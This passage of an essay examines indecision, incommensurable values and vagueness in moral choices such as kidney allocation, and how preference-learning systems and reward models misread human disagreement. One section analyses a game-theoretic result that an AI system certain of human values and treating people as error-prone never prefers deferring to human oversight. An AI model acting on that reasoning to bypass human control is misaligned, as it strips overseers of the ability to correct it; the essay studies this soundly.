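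Participants who had chosen everything on that menu got a random item from it. Those who had chosen only some of the items could pick one of these, and they lost money if they switched to an item they had passed over. So it made sense for participants to choose everything only if they would be content with any item. They chose both items in 16% of the two-item menus.

This separates indifference from preference but not from indecision. Participants could not decline to choose, so someone who couldn't compare two gift cards might have taken both or named one. We can learn more by comparing choices across menus, as Ok and Tserenjigmid do in their test for indecision, because options that are really tied must share a place in a ranking.

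Gerasimou calculated how many of each person's choices had to be discarded for the rest to fit a ranking that allows ties. For 100 of the 138 participants, discarding 15 or fewer of their 50 choices was enough, and 83% of those 100 had a ranking with at least one tie. But this method allows up to 30% of a person's choices to be exceptions, and some of those exceptions could be cases of indecision.

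Suppose we adapted this method to the kidney case. A judge who accepts a coin flip between A and B, and between A+ and B, but insists on A+ over A can't be treating both pairs as ties. The claims may still be commensurable, because the judge might be using a single scale and ignoring small differences on it, as in the "too similar" model. For example, someone might flip a coin between patients who have three and four drinks a week, and between patients who have four and five, but favour the patient who has three over the patient who has five.

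### What would make people stop declining

A coin flip or a refusal to choose shows that a person doesn't want to name a patient. It doesn't show that there is no answer, because someone who thinks one patient has the stronger claim but can't tell which may also decline. We could learn more by changing the question and seeing whether people still decline. The three views predict the following:

| Why people decline | More facts about the patients | More time | A small improvement to one claim |
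|---|---|---|---|
| There is an answer that they could find | They decline less | They decline less | They choose if the claims were exactly equal, but may miss a small difference otherwise |
| There is an answer that nobody can find | They decline less only if they lacked ordinary facts | They may go on declining | They may go on declining |
| The case is borderline | They decline less only if they lacked ordinary facts | They may go on declining | They may go on declining |
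| The claims are incommensurable or on a par | They decline less only if they lacked ordinary facts | They may go on declining, unless they commit to one side | They may go on declining |

Giving people more facts and time could reveal ordinary ignorance. But an epistemicist who thinks nobody can find the boundary makes the same predictions as someone who thinks there is no boundary, or that neither person has the better claim. New facts can also make a choice harder. Someone who favours A because A has an elderly relative may start to hesitate on learning that B has one too.

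If people do stop declining after more thought, which patient they choose may help show whether they have found an answer or merely committed to one side, as Chang suggests people can when options are on a par. Judges who have found an answer should mostly agree on it, although a shared bias could also make them agree. Those who have merely committed may settle on different patients and keep choosing them.

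Another approach would be to ask judges who should decide instead. A judge who thinks a better judge could find the answer has a reason to prefer a panel of experienced transplant doctors to a coin. If the judge knows all the facts and thinks the reasons leave the matter open, the panel has no such advantage. The same is true for an epistemicist who thinks the panel can't find the boundary either.

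## What a learning system gets wrong if it misreads the temperature

Suppose a system uses human verdicts to learn who should get a kidney, and 60% of people favour patient A over patient B. The right conclusion depends on why the other 40% disagreed.

| | There is a sharp fact | The case is borderline | The claims are incommensurable or on a par |
|---|---|---|---|
| What T measures | The size of the errors that differ between judges or occasions | How widely people's thresholds spread over the admissible ones | How widely people's weights spread over the permissible ones |
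| Whether more judges lower T | No, but independent errors cancel out, so the majority is more likely to be right | No | No |
| Whether more thought lowers T | Yes, if people can find the answer | Only if ordinary mistakes caused some of the spread | Only if ordinary mistakes caused some of the spread, or if each person commits to one side |
| Whether a 60% rate is evidence for a probability | Yes, for the probability that A's claim is stronger | Only for the probability that the next person will favour A | Only for the probability that the next person will favour A |
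| What a 50% rate implies about a slightly improved A | It is better than B, if the errors favour neither side | It may still be a borderline case | It may still be no better than B |

Even if there is a sharp fact, 60% is not the probability that A's claim is stronger. With 100 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, a 60–40 split favours A by about 3,300 to 1, while a single verdict favours A by only 1.5 to 1. If there is no fact about whose claim is stronger, the 60% helps predict what people will say but isn't evidence that A's claim is stronger.

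### One temperature for two kinds of pair

Suppose a system has scored many pairs of options, and the two scores in each pair differ by one unit. In half the pairs, one option is better, and judges favour it 95% of the time. In the other half, the options are on a par, and judges favour the higher-scoring one 55% of the time. The system then fits a single temperature to all the verdicts.

| Pairs | Verdicts for the higher-scored option | Fitted T |
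|---|---|---|
| Comparable | 95% | 0.34 |
| On a par | 55% | 4.98 |
| All together | 75% | 0.91 |

On questions that have an answer, the system treats the judges as almost three times noisier than they are, so it learns too little from each verdict. Suppose it is estimating whether an option is better by one unit or worse by one unit. At T = 0.91, each verdict shifts the odds by a factor of 3, but for a comparable pair the factor should be 19. The system therefore needs three agreeing verdicts to become as confident as it should be after one.

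When two options are on a par, the system becomes far too confident that one is better. If 100 verdicts split 55 to 45, it multiplies the odds by 3 for each of the majority's ten extra verdicts, which gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of an option that is no better than the other.

We could instead fix T at 1 and let the system adjust the scores. The comparable options would then differ by 2.94 units and those on a par by 0.20. The system would treat the second pair as nearly tied, so it can mispredict choices when one of the options improves. If people choose the improved version over the original 95% of the time, the system will expect them to choose it over the other option 96% of the time. But if the two options are on a par, the rate may hardly rise above 55%.

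Real systems also pick clear winners where people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They used two datasets, of 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers, in which several people had judged each pair. Not counting disagreements that involved only slight preferences, people disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

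One reward model, trained on combined ratings from a five-point scale, scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when people agreed which was better, 1.22 points apart when they disagreed, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Another model, which used the Boltzmann rule with T = 1, gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning when people agreed on a winner, and still 66% when most of them had called the pair a tie. Training on every person's answers instead of the majority's did not solve the problem.

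Most of these disagreements were about things like length, format or how to interpret an unclear request. They show that a reward model can hide disagreement among its judges, but not that the answers were on a par.

### Deciding when there may be no fact

A system that acts on uncertain information usually weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, asks whether we can handle moral indeterminacy in the same way. Suppose you may have promised at a party to vote for Mary, and you have since learned that Fred has much better policies. In one version of the story, you can't remember whether you promised. In another, you remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous and you were drunk enough that it was a borderline promise. A recording of the party could settle whether you promised in the first version, but not in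 the second, because you already know what you said.

An epistemicist would say that we are missing a fact in both cases, but we can't assume that we should therefore average over the possibilities. Williams imagines an outcome worth 1 if some vague condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, where we know the case is borderline. If we treat this as uncertainty about the facts and give each possibility equal credence, the expected value is 0.5, so we should prefer an alternative worth 0.8.

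We might instead be uncertain about what is valuable, and Williams thinks we should not average over that kind of uncertainty. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and we can't tell whether it is better than the alternative. Williams leans towards treating the uncertainty as factual but knows of no compelling argument for either treatment.

Expected value also fails the small-improvement test. If giving to a homeless charity and to an arts charity are both permissible because their expected values are equal, adding a penny to one donation should make it the only permissible choice, but both remain permissible.

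Suppose instead that there is no fact to be uncertain about. Williams considers a bower bird, a species that collects blue objects, and supposes that an outcome's value to the bird is the number of blue objects in it. The bird can collect either one blue object or two that are borderline blue. The best choice depends on how we treat borderline cases:

| Treatment of "this object is blue" | Value of the two borderline objects | Better choice |
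|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, with a 60% chance of being true | 1.2 | The two borderline objects |
| Neither true nor false, so the object doesn't count | 0 | The blue object |
| Both true and false, so the object counts in full | 2 | The two borderline objects |
| True to degree 0.6 | 1.2 | The two borderline objects |
| True to degree 0.4 | 0.8 | The blue object |

If 60% of people call each borderline object blue, a system might multiply by 0.6. On the first treatment, the result is right only if each object also has a 60% probability of being blue, and on the fourth, only if it is true to degree 0.6 that each object is blue. A survey doesn't establish either condition.

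Probabilities and degrees of truth can also call for different decisions. Williams suggests that if permissibility comes in degrees, we should choose the act that is permissible to the highest degree. Under ordinary uncertainty, the corresponding rule of choosing the act most likely to be right can be disastrous. Suppose one of two drugs will cure a patient and the other will kill them, but the doctor can't tell which is which. A third drug will certainly bring partial relief. The doctor should give the third drug, even though it is certainly not the best treatment.

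Williams also develops a view on which you may choose either option unless it is determinately wrong, but you have to make up your mind. If you decide that your drunken words were a promise, you should treat similar words as a promise in future. Otherwise a series of choices can leave you worse off, as when Sartre's student refused the safe passage to Britain and then accepted the dangerous one.

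This is a reason for a system not to imitate people's verdict rates by choosing at random. If it chose to stay with the mother 60% of the time, independently each day, it would repeat the student's pair of decisions 24% of the time. But a hospital system that resolved every borderline case in the same direction would always favour the same kind of patient, whereas a coin flip would give both patients a chance.

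### Why an optimiser finds no hard choices

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't identify incommensurable options because their designers build them to optimise. Many agents have several objectives, such as safety and speed for a self-driving car. The usual method is to score each option on every objective, weight the scores and add them up. When the agent compares two options, either one total is higher or the two are equal, so it can never find the options incommensurable.

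Another method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if an alternative does better on one objective and no worse on any other. A study of liver transplants in the United States simulated hundreds of allocation policies and compared their effects on deaths, regional fairness and travel distance. The researchers could rule out some policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. But once policymakers choose a policy, it ranks the patients for every liver and leaves no choice open.

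A Pareto list doesn't identify the hard choices. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on such a list, because the cake is better on one objective. The list can also include options that are equally good. An agent that gives two actions similar probabilities isn't necessarily facing a hard choice either, because the options may be equal or the agent may lack information.

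Wang argues that a language model that calls a choice hard is predicting text rather than weighing the options, so it isn't really making a choice. This objection matters less when a model carries out its own decisions, because in practice we need to know whether it stops or asks for help in the right cases. Wang accepts that training could in theory make a model label hard choices as people do, but thinks collecting suitable data on a large scale is hardly feasible.

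Wang derives three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. The first, the blockage problem, is that we can't align a system with our values by giving it one set of weights for those values if no single set is correct. This would hold even if every expert in ethics agreed, with certainty, on which values matter.

The untrustworthiness problem is that we may be reluctant to let a system make serious decisions if it never finds one hard. We would likewise think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his decision easy.

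The third, the unreliability problem, is that choices don't reveal people's values when the options are incommensurable. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking the choice over.

The untrustworthiness problem is the least convincing of these because, as Wang acknowledges, we have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to find any of them hard. The blockage problem arises only if there are no correct weights, which an epistemicist would deny. The unreliability problem is harder to avoid, because even an epistemicist must accept that people sometimes pick arbitrarily when they can't tell which option is better.

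### Can an ensemble tell ignorance from incommensurability?

As a possible solution, Wang suggests using an ensemble of models that each judge the same options. Each model would weight the objectives slightly differently, to represent one permissible way of balancing them. If all the models favour the same option, the system prefers it. If they all rate the options as equal, the system is indifferent. If they disagree, the system classifies the choice as hard.

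In the earlier example with two values, A scored 8 and 2, B scored 3 and 6, and the permissible weights on the first value ran from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose five models use weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Three rank A higher and two rank B higher, so the choice is hard. Raising A's first score to 8.2 doesn't change this split, although all five models rank the new A above the old one. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test for incommensurable options.

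But the same five models could represent ignorance. Suppose there is one correct weight and the system has only narrowed it down to between 0.3 and 0.7. An engineer might use the same five weights to cover the possibilities, and the models would disagree in the same way, before and after the small improvement. Wang says the difference lies in whether a correct set of weights exists. Whether it does is an assumption about what the models represent, and their disagreement can't confirm it.

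Whether more data helps depends on how the models learn. Ignorance should shrink with more data and a range of permissible weights should not, but the models' estimates can converge in either case. Suppose that people's weights are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and that each model estimates a single weight from a random sample of their verdicts. As the samples grow, all the estimates will approach the average of 0.5. If their standard deviation is 0.1 with 100 verdicts, it will be about 0.01 with 10,000. A wins at any weight above 0.444, so with 10,000 verdicts practically every model will favour A, even though 36% of the permissible weights favour B.

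We could avoid this by training each model on one person's verdicts. If the models still disagreed after training on plenty of data, their disagreement would reflect steady differences between people, which all three views can explain.

A system can still use an ensemble to detect when its answer depends on a contested weight. It may then hand the decision to a person or pick at random. Wang also considers letting AI agents revise their own objectives until they have a preference, as people sometimes do, but warns that this could lead them to pursue goals we don't share.

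### When a system should defer

Misreading incommensurability as error can also give a system a reason to avoid human control. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a system can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to a person who can approve its plan or stop it. They prove that if the system is certain about what the person values and treats the person as prone to error, deferring is never its best option, because the person might make the wrong decision.

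The judge in the other proof has no fixed exchange rate between two values. When forced to choose, this judge picks A over B 71% of the time, which looks like the same kind of error. A system that weights the values equally scores A half a point higher than B. By its calculation, deferring to the judge carries a 29% risk of losing half a point, an average loss of about 0.14, so it should choose A without asking.

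If the system keeps the two values separate, it can recognise that B is better on the second, and the judge's choice of B no longer looks like a loss. Benavoli and colleagues prove that with separate values, no alternative dominates deferring to a rational person, meaning none is at least as good on every value and better on one.

However, keeping the values separate doesn't guarantee that the system will defer. If the person really is prone to error and the system is certain about both values, acting alone can still be better. A system with a single scale may still defer if it is unsure what the person wants. Separate values remove only the reason to avoid oversight that comes from mistaking incommensurability for error.

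### When one temperature is good enough

Many tasks only require the system to pick an option. In the pooling example, using a separate temperature for each kind of pair wouldn't change which option has the higher score, so the system's picks would match 75% of people's verdicts either way. Wang agrees that picking arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona is fine. A single temperature also needs less data than a model with many parameters. Even Zhang and colleagues, who criticise the standard methods, say that learning from human preferences has had much success in adapting language models.

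A single temperature also makes sense when there is a known standard. In the simulations in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), β controls the quality of artificial judges. A trusted reward model supplies the right answers, so any verdict that differs from them is an error by definition.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding task by task how to handle disagreement. If people disagree because they weren't paying attention or the instructions were unclear, developers should treat the disagreement as noise and correct it. If the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, developers should record and study the disagreement. This is sensible advice, but one dataset can contain both kinds of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found factual errors alongside disagreements about whether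 a model should refuse a request.

A single temperature is therefore least suitable when the system's confidence matters, as when it weighs verdicts against other evidence or decides whether to consult someone.

### Alternatives to a single temperature

We could give each pair its own temperature, as the moderate utility model in effect does. In the pooling example, this would recover temperatures of 0.34 for the comparable pairs and 4.98 for those on a par, but only because we assumed that the options in every pair differ by one unit. A 55% share fits a difference of 0.07 units at T = 0.34 equally well. The model also ranks one option above the other in every pair unless their values are exactly equal.

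Giving each judge a separate temperature would keep the system from mistaking steady disagreement between judges for inconsistency in each judge's verdicts. But we shouldn't expect to find a few bad judges and remove them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency in rating harmful requests varied gradually from person to person, with no clear division between good and bad raters.

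Letting people answer "neither" is a more informative change. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't show why people are divided. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone answers at random, that half always choose A and half always choose B, or that everyone would say "neither" if they could.

Asking the same people again helps to separate these explanations. If two different people disagree more often than one person changes their answer, some of the disagreement is persistent. Saravanan and colleagues measure it by doubling the difference between these two rates, which gives 0 if everyone has the same chance of choosing A and 1 if half the people always choose A and half always choose B. For the kidney pair, two participants picked at random would disagree about 50% of the time. If everyone departed from their usual answer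 13.6% of the time, one person's two answers would differ about 23.5% of the time. The persistent disagreement would then be about 0.53.

Repeated questions don't reveal how many people would say "neither", so the questions have to allow that answer. Saravanan and colleagues ran simulations in which a system had to choose among averaging out noise, adapting to different people, and asking for more information. With forced choices alone, it did little better than chance. It reliably chose the right response only when questions were repeated and allowed "neither" as an answer.

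The method used by Saravanan and colleagues assumes that people who would say "neither" choose at random when they have to pick a side. In an experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, people who would have flipped a coin apparently favoured the majority patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose, which suggests their choices weren't random. "Neither" also covers ties, refusals and incomparable options, which Saravanan and colleagues say their method can't separate.

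People differ in how readily they call two options tied. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual experts did so for between 0% and 25.7% of pairs. Experts who called more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking, which may mean that they were missing real differences in quality. Wang argues that most people can't reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, so offering "incommensurable" as a separate answer might not help much.

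A system could also represent disagreement in its values. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Given one pair of answers that people disagree about and one that they agree about, these models are 16 percentage points more likely than standard ones to identify the disputed pair.

But separate distributions have the same flaw as ranges of value, because they don't show how two options' scores vary together. A set of complete value functions avoids this, since every function can rank an improved A above the old one even if the functions place B differently in the ranking.

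*The Specification Trap* (2025) regards such incomplete rankings as a real improvement on a single scale, because it holds that some conflicts of value have no right weighting. But the set can't include every weighting. If the weight on the first value could be anything from 0 to 1, A wouldn't be better than B even with a first score of 8,000, because B would still win if only the second value mattered. With weights limited to between 0.3 and 0.7, A is better once its first score passes about 12.3. Someone has to choose those limits, and human verdicts alone don't reveal them, because some people may be using weights that aren't permissible. If the limits are too wide, the system will ask for help with easy decisions, and if they are too narrow, it will again pick a winner between options that are on a par.
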